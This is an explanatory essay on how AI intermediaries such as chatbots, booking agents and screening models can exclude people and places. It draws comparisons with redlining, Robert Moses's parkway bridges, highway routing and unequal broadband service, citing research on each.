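# How AI Intermediaries Can Cut People and Places Off

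## How AI intermediaries decide what can be reached

An AI intermediary is an AI system that stands between a person and what they seek, and selects, ranks, refuses or transacts. Examples include chatbots that recommend hotels, the summaries above search results, and software that sorts loan applications for a bank. An AI agent is an AI intermediary that acts for its user, for example by searching, booking or paying. Human intermediaries such as travel agents and newspaper editors have always left out some people and places. AI intermediaries do too, and they can do so at several points in a single task, so the person often cannot tell where an option was left out.

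Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent to book a room in a small town for Friday night, a ride from the station, and dinner nearby. She is nineteen, pays with a prepaid card, and would be happiest in a family guesthouse on the edge of town that she has never heard of. Whether she ends up there depends on whether the guesthouse is reachable, meaning that people can find it, be approved and receive service through the channel they use. She must also be reachable to businesses on that channel, which need to be able to find, approve and serve her.

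### Five steps of one trip

The agent first assembles a candidate set, the options it will choose among. It may draw on what its language model learned in training, a web search, a map company's listings or a booking site's feed. If the guesthouse has only a phone number and a sign on the road, it appears in none of these, and no later step can add it. Researchers have begun to measure how often assistants omit real places in this way. The traveller may also get fewer options if she writes in a language the agent handles badly.

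Eligibility rules then set the conditions a person must meet before a business will serve them. One hotel accepts only guests aged twenty-one or older. The ride company has closed an account in the traveller's name, perhaps because it confused her records with somebody else's. Refusing someone who meets the rules is a false rejection. False rejections are hard to notice when an agent applies the rules on a person's behalf, because the agent leaves the hotel out of its answer. Filters can also exclude places. For example, an agent that considers only restaurants with fifty or more reviews will skip one that opened last month.

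The agent ranks the options that remain after filtering. A booking site might show twenty hotels on a screen and two hundred more as the traveller scrolls, while a chat reply tends to name three or four. A hotel ranked fifth on the site loses some customers, but if a chat reply names only four, the fifth hotel loses nearly all the customers who would have come that way. A vague impression that the area is unsafe could be enough to push a hotel down to fifth.

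Completing a transaction is a separate hurdle because the agent has to get through someone else's website and pay. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) describes retailers allowing agents different amounts of access, with Amazon blocking outside agents altogether. A restaurant whose booking page blocks automated visitors loses the traveller's booking, even though it would have welcomed her. Her agent may also be unable to book a hotel with her prepaid card if the hotel requires a credit card for the deposit.

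Finally, someone has to drive the traveller to the guesthouse. Companies that deliver, drive or sell do so only within a service area. If the ride company's boundary is two streets short of the guesthouse, she can be left at the station with a confirmed room and no ride to it, even if the software completed every earlier step correctly.

### Judged badly, or not seen at all

Some of these losses follow from an AI system's judgement about the person or place, while others happen because it made no judgement. In *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion*, a Brookings Institution policy proposal, the MIT economist Catherine Tucker (2025) argues that rules about AI fairness focus almost entirely on wrong judgements and overlook missing ones. She uses the term algorithmic exclusion for cases where an AI system has too little data on someone to return any output about them. She compares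 this to a car's GPS in a tunnel, which cannot give directions without the car's position, however good its map and software are.

Tucker's main example is a system that screens loan applications. An auditor could compare approval rates by race or gender and find no problem, even though applicants without credit histories, formal employment records or stable addresses are never scored. Tucker argues that the standard methods for filling in missing values need some data to work from, and that in many real systems, including ones at or close to credit bureaus, missing data produces no prediction. She writes that the people most exposed include those on low incomes, new immigrants, and survivors of domestic violence who use an alias.

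The idea also applies to places, since a guesthouse with no web page is like a business with no credit history. But missing data explains only part of what can go wrong on the trip. The hotel that refuses the nineteen-year-old knows her age, and a review-based filter that demotes a restaurant uses data about that restaurant. More data might help the guesthouse, but it wouldn't help a traveller refused because of her age. Visibility isn't always a benefit, either. Tucker makes exceptions for systems built to find people in order to deny them something, such as immigration enforcement databases, and for people who deliberately leave no digital trail.

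A system can fill a gap in someone's record by guessing from people who resemble them. The guess may rely on a proxy, which is a piece of data, such as a postcode, that stands in for a trait such as race. American mortgage lenders used neighbourhoods in much this way under redlining. Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination that can result. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, as when a driver cancels on passengers because they are black. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking rule falls harder on a protected group without sufficient justification. A ride company that stops collecting passengers from certain postcodes could be guilty of either. Choosing the postcodes because of who lives there would be disparate treatment. If the company chose them because of cost and the burden falls mostly on a protected group, whether it is disparate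 impact depends on how well cost justifies the rule.

Missing data can produce the same lopsided result without a proxy. Tucker points out that American credit scores have traditionally counted mortgage payments but ignored rent. In the 2023 figures she uses, black households occupied 8 per cent of owner-occupied homes but 19 per cent of rented ones. A reliable tenant therefore looks quite different to a lender from a reliable homeowner, even when the data doesn't include race.

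### Small losses in a row

The traveller has to get through all five steps, so the success rates multiply. If each step lets 90 per cent of people through, and the steps are independent, the share who finish is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. If each step lets 98 per cent through, the share is 90 per cent. In the first case, a company responsible for a single step could truthfully report that it serves nine people in ten, even though about four in ten fail to complete the trip.

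The 59 per cent figure assumes that failures at each step are independent. If the same tenth of people failed at every step, 90 per cent would finish, but all the failures would fall on that one group.

AI shopping agents still often fail to find a suitable product. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes a trial in which the payments company Visa told 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Each agent made 15 shopping trips, and only 57 per cent of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or even a suitable suggestion. Many agents went wrong before payment, while choosing a product, because they misunderstood what the shopper wanted or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work for games.

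### When the alternatives share a model

Alternatives work differently from steps, because a traveller needs only one of them to accept her. Suppose five booking platforms each refuse 20 per cent of people. If their refusals are independent, all five refuse the same person about 0.03 per cent of the time (0.2⁵), or 320 people in a million. If all five run one model on the same data, they refuse the same 20 per cent, or 200,000 people in a million. Each platform's refusal rate is the same in both cases, so checking the rate at any one platform would show no change. This is called correlated exclusion, in which several gatekeepers refuse the same person or place because they share a rule, a data source or a model.

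*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) turns this comparison into a measure by dividing the share of people whom every gatekeeper fails by the share expected if the gatekeepers failed independently. A score of 1 means no more overlap than chance, and the five platforms with one model would score 625. In the paper's experiments, training different systems on the same data reliably raised the score. Building them on the same foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular jobs, had mixed effects that depended on how developers adapted it.

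Sharing of this kind is common because few organisations can afford to build their own systems. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), more than 60 per cent of Fortune 100 companies used the same résumé-screening service.

Commercial systems from different companies also have overlapping failures. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined products that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others sold between 2020 and 2022. On one set of spoken commands, three speech recognisers failed on about 22, 26 and 47 per cent of recordings. If their failures had been independent, all three would have failed on under 3 per cent of recordings, but they all failed on 12.9 per cent. Some recordings may be harder than others, which would produce overlap even if the systems shared no components, and the comparison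 does not account for this. More worryingly, when a product improved, it was less likely to fix the cases that every rival also got wrong. These made up 27 per cent of the errors an improving system could have fixed, but only 10 per cent of those it did fix.

Hiring provides the closest evidence on language models, since a job applicant, like the traveller, can try elsewhere after being turned down. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 models rate real résumés and then simulated firms that each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms decided independently, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If every firm used the same ranking, 75 per cent would get none. When each firm picked a model at random, the figure was around 20 per cent. Having a choice of suppliers therefore shuts out far fewer people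 than a single shared ranking, but far more than independent decisions would. The more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes coincided, which suggests that better models may not solve the problem.

A newer experiment traces part of the cause to post-training, the later stage of training that teaches models to follow instructions. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten open models, each from a different company, to choose between two candidates for a job. They counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. The rate was 5.6 per cent for base models, which have had only their first training on text, and 17.3 per cent for the same models after post-training. Most of the rise came from agreement about skills and qualifications, so some of these rejections are presumably right. But the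 rate was also higher for older candidates (20.1 per cent) than for younger ones (14.5 per cent), although only the names and graduation dates on the profiles varied.

Brian Hedden and Manish Raghavan of MIT argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that the worry about exclusion is mistaken, because when the number of jobs is fixed, one shared algorithm leaves exactly as many people jobless as many different ones do. If two firms take turns hiring one person each from three candidates, a shared ranking leaves out the lowest-ranked candidate, and different rankings still leave out one person. The five-platform arithmetic holds only where each gatekeeper accepts everyone above a fixed score, because more diverse gatekeepers then accept more people in total. Kim and colleagues found some support for Hedden and Raghavan's argument in a simulated market with one vacancy per firm.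 When all the firms shared a model, the applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better, and people who could send only a few applications were at less of a disadvantage.

This is a good argument about jobs, but it does not seem to apply to much of the traveller's trip. A minimum age or a fraud check is a fixed threshold, and a ride company that bans one passenger does not take on another in their place. Short lists of recommendations seem more like jobs because each has a fixed number of slots, but one hotel can appear on every list at once. If five assistants each recommend three hotels, they may send people to fifteen hotels, or to the same three until those sell out. Hedden and Raghavan also note that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one shared algorithm than in the combined effect of many, and this advantage does apply to travel.

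### How far people have handed over the choosing

By late 2026, a large share of Americans were consulting AI intermediaries, but very few were letting them complete tasks. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February. About four in ten used chatbots to search for information, 13 per cent got news from them, and six in ten read the AI summaries on search pages. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026), which draws on the same research, reports that 49 per cent had ever used a chatbot, up from 33 per cent in 2024.

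The gap between using AI for advice and letting it act is clearest in shopping. More than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to choose, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150 (Manic, *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, 2026). In survey figures from Wahba, 54 per cent of adults had used AI for some shopping task, but only 23 per cent trusted it to handle a transaction. AI assistants still accounted for under 1 per cent of retailers' web traffic in November, though that traffic grew by 91 per cent in a year, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). Agents are also gaining the means to buy, such as the "Wallet" OpenAI introduced in November, which lets them pay by card within limits the customer sets.

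For now, AI intermediaries have most of their influence in the early steps. An assistant that never mentions the guesthouse already affects many travellers, while a booking page that refuses agents affects few. Use also varies by age. Gottfried and colleagues found that roughly three-quarters of Americans aged 65 and over never use chatbots, and that about seven in ten non-users of all ages think they are unlikely to start within a year. If a business took bookings mainly through agents, those people would find it hard to reach, however well the agents worked.

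## How redlining worked and what it did

On the Line's *Federal Lending and Redlining* defines redlining as deciding on a mortgage by the racial and economic make-up of a whole neighbourhood instead of by the applicant and the house. The name probably comes from the red shading that a federal agency used in the 1930s for the areas it rated worst. Redlining is an obvious comparison for AI intermediaries because a lender also stands between people and something they seek. But economists disagree about which of two agencies did the damage, and how the comparison applies depends on the answer.

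### Two agencies with different jobs

Congress set up the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) in 1933 as an emergency programme to buy troubled mortgages from lenders and give the borrowers easier terms. By June 1936, when it stopped lending, it had refinanced nearly one in five American homeowners with a mortgage. In the autumn of 1935, with about 90 per cent of that lending done, its staff began surveying cities. They asked local estate agents and lenders how risky each neighbourhood was, and drew maps of 239 cities in four colours: green for grade A, blue for B, yellow for C and red for D. Their forms covered the age and condition of the houses and the "infiltration" of black or foreign families. According to the notes on one red area in Tacoma, Washington, it might have rated a low yellow without its black and poor foreign residents.

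The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), created in 1934, insured loans made by private lenders, which protected the lender if the borrower stopped paying. In return the lender had to charge less interest, accept a smaller deposit and allow longer for repayment. Congress told the FHA to insure only "economically sound" loans and to revive house-building. According to the Chicago Fed policy brief *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* (2022), officials took soundness to mean avoiding core urban neighbourhoods and neighbourhoods whose racial make-up might change. *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps*, by Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, quotes the FHA's 1934 manual, which listed the arrival of "undesirable racial or nationality groups" among the reasons to lower a neighbourhood's rating.

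The FHA applied this idea block by block. *The HOLC Maps* (Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues, 2023) describes mapping instructions that the agency helped write in July 1935. Surveyors marked every block where at least 10 per cent of households were not white, and joined four or more neighbouring marked blocks into a "non-white economic area". They grouped the remaining blocks by average rent. For cities without a block survey, Homer Hoyt, the FHA's principal housing economist, recommended average rent as the best substitute.

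A family in an ineligible area could still buy a house. It might borrow from a savings and loan association, a type of lender that mostly stayed out of the FHA system. Or it might sign a contract sale, in which the seller kept ownership until the final payment and the buyer could lose everything paid so far by missing a single payment. But the family lost access to the FHA's terms, which mattered more each year. By 1949 the FHA insured the mortgages on a third of newly built homes.

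### Comparing neighbours across a line

Redlining is known mostly through the HOLC's maps, which survived. Aaronson and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago tried to measure what a lower grade did to a neighbourhood. They matched the maps of 149 cities to censuses from 1910 to 2010 and compared people living within a quarter of a mile of either side of a border between grades, who had much the same access to jobs, transport and shops.

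The mapmakers put borders where neighbourhoods already differed, so this comparison would be misleading on its own. In 1910 the black share of residents was about 3 percentage points higher on the red side of red-yellow borders than on the yellow side. By 1930, before any map existed, the gap was about 7 points.

They therefore looked for lines that resembled HOLC borders but weren't. They laid a grid of half-mile squares over each city and kept the edges where the HOLC had drawn nothing. For each line, a statistical model estimated the probability *p*, called a propensity score, that the HOLC would have put a border there, based on the gaps between the line's two sides from 1910 to 1930 in race, home ownership, house values, rents and other measures. Each grid line then got a weight of *p*/(1 − *p*), so a line with *p* = 0.8 counted as 4 and a line with *p* = 0.2 counted as 0.25. After weighting,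 the grid lines showed nearly the same gaps and trends up to 1930 as the real borders. Any difference between the gaps at the real borders and those at the weighted grid lines that appeared later is the estimated effect of the maps.

The racial gap across the grid lines had closed by about 1960, but across the real red-yellow borders it kept widening, to 11 percentage points in 1970, and was still about 3 points in 2010. House values were about 16 per cent lower on the red side in 1930 and 27 per cent lower in 1980, while the gap across the grid lines had disappeared by 1950. Home ownership stayed 3 to 4 points lower on the red side until 1980, then the gap narrowed. Rents were also lower on the red side, but that gap shrank steadily after 1950.

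Yellow areas next to blue ones did worse in some respects, although almost no black families lived in either before the maps. In 2010 home ownership was still about 7 points lower on the yellow side, compared with about 2 points lower on the red side of red-yellow borders. Perhaps lenders were already avoiding red areas, so a bad grade made more difference to yellow ones, but Aaronson and colleagues do not settle on an explanation. They also repeated the analysis using only the borders that, according to their model, the HOLC was least likely to draw. Some of these may exist only because a mapmaker had to close a shape. These borders had essentially no racial gap before 1930, but the red-yellow ones had a gap of 9 points by 1970. The yellow-blue gap in home ownership in 2010, however, was only half as large at these borders.

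Another test compares whole cities instead of using borders. The HOLC mapped only cities with at least 40,000 people, so Aaronson and colleagues compared 27 mapped cities just above that size with 26 unmapped cities just below it. In 1930 average home ownership was 48 per cent in the mapped cities and 46 per cent in the others. By 1980 it was 55 and 58 per cent respectively, so it had risen 5 points less in the mapped cities. House values and rents also grew more slowly there, and the black share of residents rose faster. The same comparison around 25,000 people, a cutoff the HOLC did not use, showed no such pattern.

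They conclude that from 1950 to 1980 the maps accounted for 15 to 30 per cent of the overall gap between red and yellow neighbourhoods in home ownership and the black share of residents, and 40 per cent of the gap in house values. Most of the effects faded after 1970, possibly because of the fair lending laws of that period.

### Loans that came before the maps

The HOLC's maps could have had these effects only if lenders used them, which critics dispute. In *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2021) collected more than 16,000 loans from Baltimore, Peoria in Illinois, and Greensboro in North Carolina. They used county land records because the FHA had destroyed its records of where it insured loans. They then placed each loan on the HOLC's later maps and looked up the borrowers in the census.

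| | Baltimore | Peoria | Greensboro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of homeowners in areas later shaded red | 23.4% | 29.8% | 18.6% |
| Share of HOLC loans in those areas | 23.2% | 19.4% | 17.1% |
| Share of FHA-insured loans in those areas | 1.6% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| FHA-insured loans to black borrowers | 25 | 0 | 1 |
| All FHA-insured loans | 3,540 | 556 | 238 |

The HOLC, whose maps became the symbol of redlining, lent freely in the areas it would later colour red. In Baltimore, Black borrowers received about 10 per cent of its loans, though they made up 4 per cent of homeowners. The FHA insured very few loans in the areas later coloured red. It began insuring loans in the three cities in spring 1935 and was already avoiding those areas in 1935 and 1936. The HOLC finished the maps between May 1937 and October 1938, and where the FHA insured loans hardly changed after that.

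The evidence above covers only three cities, but newer national figures point the same way. Hamm (2026), in *Exclusionary federal mortgage lending widened racial wealth gap in the US*, reports on a study in *Nature* that matched more than 100,000 federally backed mortgages in 38 states to the census. Between 1935 and 1947, only 2 per cent of FHA loans went to black borrowers, although black people were 10 per cent of the population. The population comparison overstates the gap because fewer black families could afford to buy, but black families were still about 4.5 per cent of non-farm homeowners, more than twice their share of FHA loans. Foreign-born borrowers got 10 per cent of FHA loans, and foreign-born people were just over 9 per cent of the population.

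Eleven of the Baltimore loans to black borrowers were in one small neighbourhood, Morgan Park, which a black college had developed for black residents. It had good suburban houses, covenants that kept white people out, and streets that did not connect to the white neighbourhood next door. The FHA's manual warned against racial mixing and older city housing, and Morgan Park had neither, so the FHA could insure black borrowers there without departing from the manual. Almost nobody was building new suburbs for black families, so this rule about neighbourhoods kept out nearly all black applicants without mentioning them individually.

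### How much of the red was about race

In the nine northern cities that Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues studied, 97 per cent of black residents lived in areas that the HOLC's maps shaded red, but 82 per cent of the people in those areas were white. The researchers scored how distressed each small district was using only non-racial census data, such as rents, occupations and house prices. Red districts with many black residents were poorer than red districts with few, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the mapmakers had marked down well-off black neighbourhoods because of race.

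They also found an unusual cluster of black households on the red side of red-yellow borders, within 100 metres of the line, which suggests that mapmakers sometimes bent a line to include them. Moving every such border 100 metres inward would take about 20 per cent of black households out of the red areas. Removing only the unusual cluster would take out 2.8 per cent, as the paper describes it. From these two exercises they estimate that racial bias in drawing the maps explains 4 to 20 per cent of the concentration of black households in red areas, although the lower figure does not match the 2.8 per cent.

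This figure covers only where the lines went, not how much of redlining or segregation racism explains. Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues attribute the rest mainly to discrimination in jobs, housing and city services that predated the maps and had left black families few places to live except the poorest districts.

Cragun and Barnett (2025), in *The Impact of 1930s Maps of Mortgage Risk on Modern Home Ownership*, digitised the 1940 census blocks of Birmingham, Alabama, and found that households on the lower-graded side of a border were already about 10 percentage points less likely to own their home than close neighbours on the other side. Modern data alone would make the maps appear responsible for a gap that existed when the HOLC drew them. This is a bigger problem for simple border comparisons than for Aaronson and colleagues, who found earlier gaps themselves and designed their method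 to remove them. Their method cannot rule out that local estate agents knew something about a neighbourhood's future that the census did not record.

### What the dispute leaves standing

Researchers may never settle whether private lenders saw the HOLC's maps, which the agency kept confidential. In one letter, a Chicago real estate man hoped to "borrow" a map while an official wasn't looking. Aaronson and colleagues take the letter as a sign that maps leaked, while Fishback, Rose and colleagues think it shows that officials were not supposed to share them.

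The positions are closer than they seem, though. Aaronson and colleagues say their estimates include the FHA's influence wherever the two agencies' boundaries coincide. In Chicago, where a version of the FHA's map survives, the agencies gave the same grade to areas holding 82 per cent of the population. Much of the measured harm could therefore be real but caused by the FHA. The comparison of cities is the hardest result to explain this way, because the FHA worked in cities on both sides of the 40,000 population line, but that comparison is based on 53 small cities.

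Neither side disputes that the FHA excluded black neighbourhoods, and its influence went beyond the loans it insured. In January 1937, four months before the HOLC finished its Baltimore map, a lender there wrote that FHA approval of one property on a block gave his firm "a gauge by which to judge mortgage loans on other properties", and that other Baltimore institutions did the same. These lenders could learn the FHA's eligibility rule without a map, by watching what it approved, and then apply the rule to loans the FHA had nothing to do with. Savings and loan associations kept lending in places the FHA avoided, so the exclusion was never total.

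### What carries over to software

The FHA is the closest match to modern gatekeepers because it was one body whose rule many others copied. This produced correlated exclusion, much as a shared résumé-screening service can. A fraud-scoring company could end up in the same position if shops and booking sites began treating its approval as a general sign that a customer was safe, even for purchases it never scored.

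The maps also suggest that deleting race from the data would not help much. Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues argue that the black districts would almost certainly have been red even if the mapmakers had not known who lived there, because rents and house prices already reflected decades of discrimination. Software that rates neighbourhoods by price, age of housing or past investment is open to the same problem. Federal surveyors had counted Peoria's 1,167 blocks one by one, and the FHA used the counts to decide where not to insure, so this was not the exclusion through missing data that Tucker worries about.

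Other features of redlining do not carry over to AI intermediaries. The FHA had a federal guarantee behind it and a written manual that historians can still quote, whereas a language model may avoid a neighbourhood without any written rule, and possibly without anyone intending it. The stakes usually differ too. A family that could not get a mortgage in 1938 might lose decades of rising house value, while a traveller whose assistant leaves out a guesthouse loses a night there. The guesthouse owner may lose many such nights, so their position is more like the family's.

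The evidence will also be different. Economists could study redlining because the lines stayed in place for decades and county offices kept the deeds, though the deeds record only loans that were made, not families who were turned away or never applied. An assistant's answers can change with the user and the wording, and there is no public register of what it recommended. But a researcher can ask a chatbot the same question a thousand times, changing only the neighbourhood, and nobody could run that test on an FHA underwriter in 1935.

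## Bridges, highways and broadband that cut people off

The FHA kept families out with a rule, which an agency can rewrite. Roads, bridges and cables can also keep people out, and they stay in place long after their builders have gone. It is hard to establish whether anyone has deliberately built one for that purpose. Scholars have argued about it for decades, mostly over the low bridges on the parkways of Long Island, New York.

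### The low bridges of Long Island

Robert Moses built roads, parks and bridges in and around New York from the 1920s to the 1970s, including Jones Beach State Park on Long Island and the parkways (landscaped roads for cars) that led there. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner pointed out that some of the roughly two hundred overpasses on these parkways had only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, while buses were twelve feet tall. In his account, Moses chose the height to keep buses off the parkways, and with them the poor and black New Yorkers who relied on public transport. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach. Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, *The Power Broker*, and used it to argue that a design can settle who gets access to something before anyone uses it.

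The sociologist Bernward Joerges, in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999), thought the story was mostly legend. He traced Caro's evidence to two interviews. Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who worked for Moses, told Caro that Moses had instructed him to build the bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, noticed the low bridges decades later and measured one at eleven feet. Koppelman's testimony adds little about what Moses wanted, because he inferred the motive from the height alone.

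Joerges also doubted that the bridges could have had much effect. American parkways generally barred buses and lorries, a practice dating back to nineteenth-century carriage drives, and he found only one exception, the road from Washington to Mount Vernon. Raising the bridges would have cost a great deal and helped only vehicles that could not legally use the road. People without cars could reach the shore by rail or by the ordinary roads that ran beside and across the parkways. Jones Beach still stayed white, but Joerges thinks black families had many other reasons to go elsewhere. Moses mentioned one in 1951, when he told the mayor that the 80-cent fare was sending poorer families to crowded Coney Island instead. Joerges called Moses a "structural racist" but found no explicitly racist schemes.

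Caro's later recollection of Shapiro partly answers the point about the bus ban. In an interview excerpted in *Robert Moses Is A Racist Whatever*, Caro remembers Shapiro explaining that Moses's side got legislation passed to forbid buses, then built the bridges low in case the law changed, because a bridge is very hard to tear down. But if parkways everywhere barred buses, we can learn little about Moses from the ban itself.

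Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell, doubted the story until he measured 20 of the original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway and compared them with 20 on other parkways of the period, according to History News Network's *Fact Check*. In Newsday's *Biden plan engenders debate over infrastructure and racism*, he said the Southern State clearances were usually a foot or more lower. He concluded that Shapiro had been right.

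This is a problem for Joerges's claim that Moses did nothing different from other parks commissioners. It also weakens the explanation reported by the historian Kenneth Jackson, who says that the landscape architect in charge of the bridges attributed their height to cost. Every parkway builder could save money by building low, so cost explains the difference only if Moses was under more pressure to save than the others.

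My reading of "intent" here would be that Moses probably did want buses kept off for good, because Shapiro's testimony and Campanella's measurements agree.

The racial motive is less certain. The evidence for it is almost entirely Shapiro's memory as Caro reports it, although neither Joerges nor Campanella disputes that Moses was prejudiced. Even if Moses intended what Caro describes, the bridges probably kept few people out while the ban lasted, because no bus could legally have driven under them.

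### Where the interstates went

The harm done by urban highways is much better documented. Under the Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956, the federal government paid 90 per cent of the cost of the interstates and let state and local officials choose the routes. More than a million people lost their homes in the first two decades of construction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The racist history of America's interstate highway boom* (2021). In Nashville, officials added a curve to Interstate 40 in 1967 that spared a white community and destroyed hundreds of homes and businesses in a black one.

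The usual defence is cost. A city has to pay owners the market value of their land, and Campanella told Newsday that planners therefore go where land is cheapest, which tends to be where poor people live. He thinks "classism" describes this more accurately than racism, and points out that New York's expressways also destroyed a Scandinavian community in Brooklyn and a Jewish one in the Bronx.

The economist Pablo Valenzuela Casasempere (2023) tested this defence in *Highway Site Selection and Race*, using 1950 census tracts (small districts). Within each city, tracts that housed a larger share of the city's black residents were more likely to get a highway, even after adjustments for home values, rents, incomes, distance from the centre, slope and nearby rivers. A one-standard-deviation increase in a tract's black population raised its chance of getting a highway as much as a 19 to 26 per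 cent fall in land prices would have. Cheap land therefore doesn't explain the whole pattern.

Valenzuela Casasempere then examined who chose the routes. In 1955 the Bureau of Public Roads gave every member of Congress a book of maps with proposed routes through 100 metropolitan areas. Where black people lived predicted the routes that states later built but not the routes on those maps, which suggests that state and local officials were responsible. He reads this as evidence of deliberate plans, but the data cannot show whether officials wanted to remove black residents or tended to build wherever people were least able to object. Lower-income neighbourhoods often lobbied against highways without success, according to *Interstates and Inequality* (2024). However, Valenzuela Casasempere found no general tendency to use highways as walls between black and white districts, and he cites a study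 of Detroit in which land value best predicted the routes and race played no part.

The later effects on these neighbourhoods are less clear. *Neighborhood Evolution and Infrastructure Provision* (Valenzuela-Casasempere, 2024), a preliminary paper, matched tracts that got a highway with similar tracts that did not, across 62 metropolitan areas. Two decades later, the highway tracts had 10.4 per cent fewer people and 18.3 per cent fewer black residents than their matches, with no clear change in the number of white residents. Valenzuela-Casasempere's 2023 paper had found the reverse, with white residents leaving and the black population holding steady. The newer paper still found that pattern in tracts that began with many black residents, so the effect may depend on the kind of neighbourhood. Both papers found that the total population fell.

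### Counting the friendships that never formed

Friendships that never began are harder to count than demolished houses because they leave no gap in the census or any other record. Aiello, Vybornova and colleagues (2024) found a way to estimate how many are missing in *Urban highways are barriers to social ties*, published in *PNAS* in 2025. They used Twitter data from 2012 and 2013, when the app attached precise coordinates to tweets by default, to locate the homes of 982,459 users in the 50 largest American metropolitan areas. They then drew a straight line between the homes of each pair of users who followed each other, about 2.7 million lines in all, and counted how many crossed a highway.

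The number of ties that cross a highway means little without an estimate of how many would cross if highways made no difference. To get that estimate, the researchers rewired the network at random, ignoring highways. Each user kept the same number of ties, but a computer replaced the person at the other end with somebody who lived about as far away, favouring densely populated areas. The barrier score of a stretch of highway is the number of crossings in the rewired network minus the real number, divided by the real number. On one stretch in Detroit, 94 real ties and 152 rewired ones crossed the road, so the score is (152 − 94)/94, or 62 per cent. For a whole city, the researchers calculated a similar ratio for ties of each length up to 10 kilometres and took the average.

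All 50 cities had positive scores, from 2 per cent in New York to 16 per cent in Cleveland. The gap was widest between people who lived less than 5 kilometres apart and faded beyond 20 kilometres, as we would expect if highways stop walkers and help drivers. At the shortest distances, highways scored about 12 per cent, main roads 8 per cent and residential streets 4 per cent. Residential streets are hardly barriers, so a few points of the highway score probably come from something else, such as neighbourhood edges that happen to follow streets.

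Highways also tend to run between districts that differ in income and race, and those differences could reduce friendships even without a road. Aiello and colleagues therefore compared about 2.7 million pairs of census tracts, controlling for distance, population, income gaps and whether the two tracts had the same racial majority. Pairs with more highways between them still had fewer ties, and the association was about as large as the one for income.

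They also examined nine cities where historians have linked particular highways to segregation, and all of those highways scored high. This is limited evidence that highways divide people, because the divisions may have come first. In Austin, for example, Interstate 35 follows an avenue that was already a line of enforced segregation. The researchers say their method cannot establish cause, which would require data from before and after a highway opened or closed. Their data also comes from Twitter users, who are not typical residents. Brinkman and Lin (2022) used a different method in *Freeway Revolts!* and also found evidence that highways act as barriers. They attribute a third of the freeways' effect on central-city decline in Chicago to a worse quality of life near the road, and name barrier effects as a major reason.

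### Fast lines and slow lines

Cleveland, which had the highest barrier score, was also the subject of a report that helped popularise the term digital redlining. In *AT&T's Digital Redlining of Cleveland* (2017), the National Digital Inclusion Alliance and a local group, Connect Your Community, used the company's own filings to show that it had not extended its faster network to most of the city's poorest blocks. Digital redlining now generally means giving some neighbourhoods worse internet service along lines of income or race. A household in one of these neighbourhoods may be inside a company's service area and still be unable to buy a usable connection.

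The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, measured this address by address in 2022. Its reporters Leon Yin and Aaron Sankin collected more than 800,000 offers from AT&T, Verizon, EarthLink and CenturyLink in 38 cities. All four companies routinely charged some neighbourhoods the same price for speeds below 25 megabits per second as they charged others for 200 or more. The worst offers went to poorer areas in nine cities out of ten, and to the least white areas in two-thirds of the cities with enough data to compare. In all 22 cities with digitised HOLC maps, the worst offers went disproportionately to areas once shaded red.

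The companies did not dispute the differences but denied intending to discriminate. A trade group said that old copper networks are expensive to maintain, which would explain why a slow line isn't cheaper. AT&T objected that the analysis ignored its discounted plans for poorer households. Cost could also explain where the fast lines stop. Laying fibre along a street costs much the same whether five households subscribe or fifty, so a company will start where homes are close together and it expects many customers.

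Researchers can test this the way Valenzuela Casasempere tested land prices, by comparing neighbourhoods with similar housing density and competition and checking whether income or race still predicts the offer. The difficulty is deciding whether to adjust for expected demand. Few people subscribe to a slow, overpriced service, so low take-up may result from earlier neglect. Adjusting for demand will make the company look fairer than it is, but analysts who don't adjust will blame the company for a real difference in revenue.

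In *Decoding the Divide* (2023), Udit Paul and colleagues collected broadband plans for 837,000 addresses in 30 cities and calculated how many megabits per second each dollar bought. The figure could vary by as much as 600 per cent within a single city, and average income strongly influenced which areas got fibre. Cable companies also offered up to 30 per cent more speed per dollar where they faced a fibre rival. A rival's network does not lower a cable company's costs, so costs alone cannot explain what it offers. American rules on digital discrimination take economic feasibility into account, so how far costs explain unequal service also matters in law.

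### Intent, foreseeable effect and durability

Winner did not think exclusion had to be deliberate. In the 1970s disabled Americans pointed out that buses, buildings and pavements kept them out of public life, and he put this down to long neglect. His other example is a tomato-harvesting machine developed at the University of California. It cost more than $50,000, and the number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Nobody has shown that its developers wanted to ruin small farmers, but its price made it predictable that small farmers would struggle to afford one.

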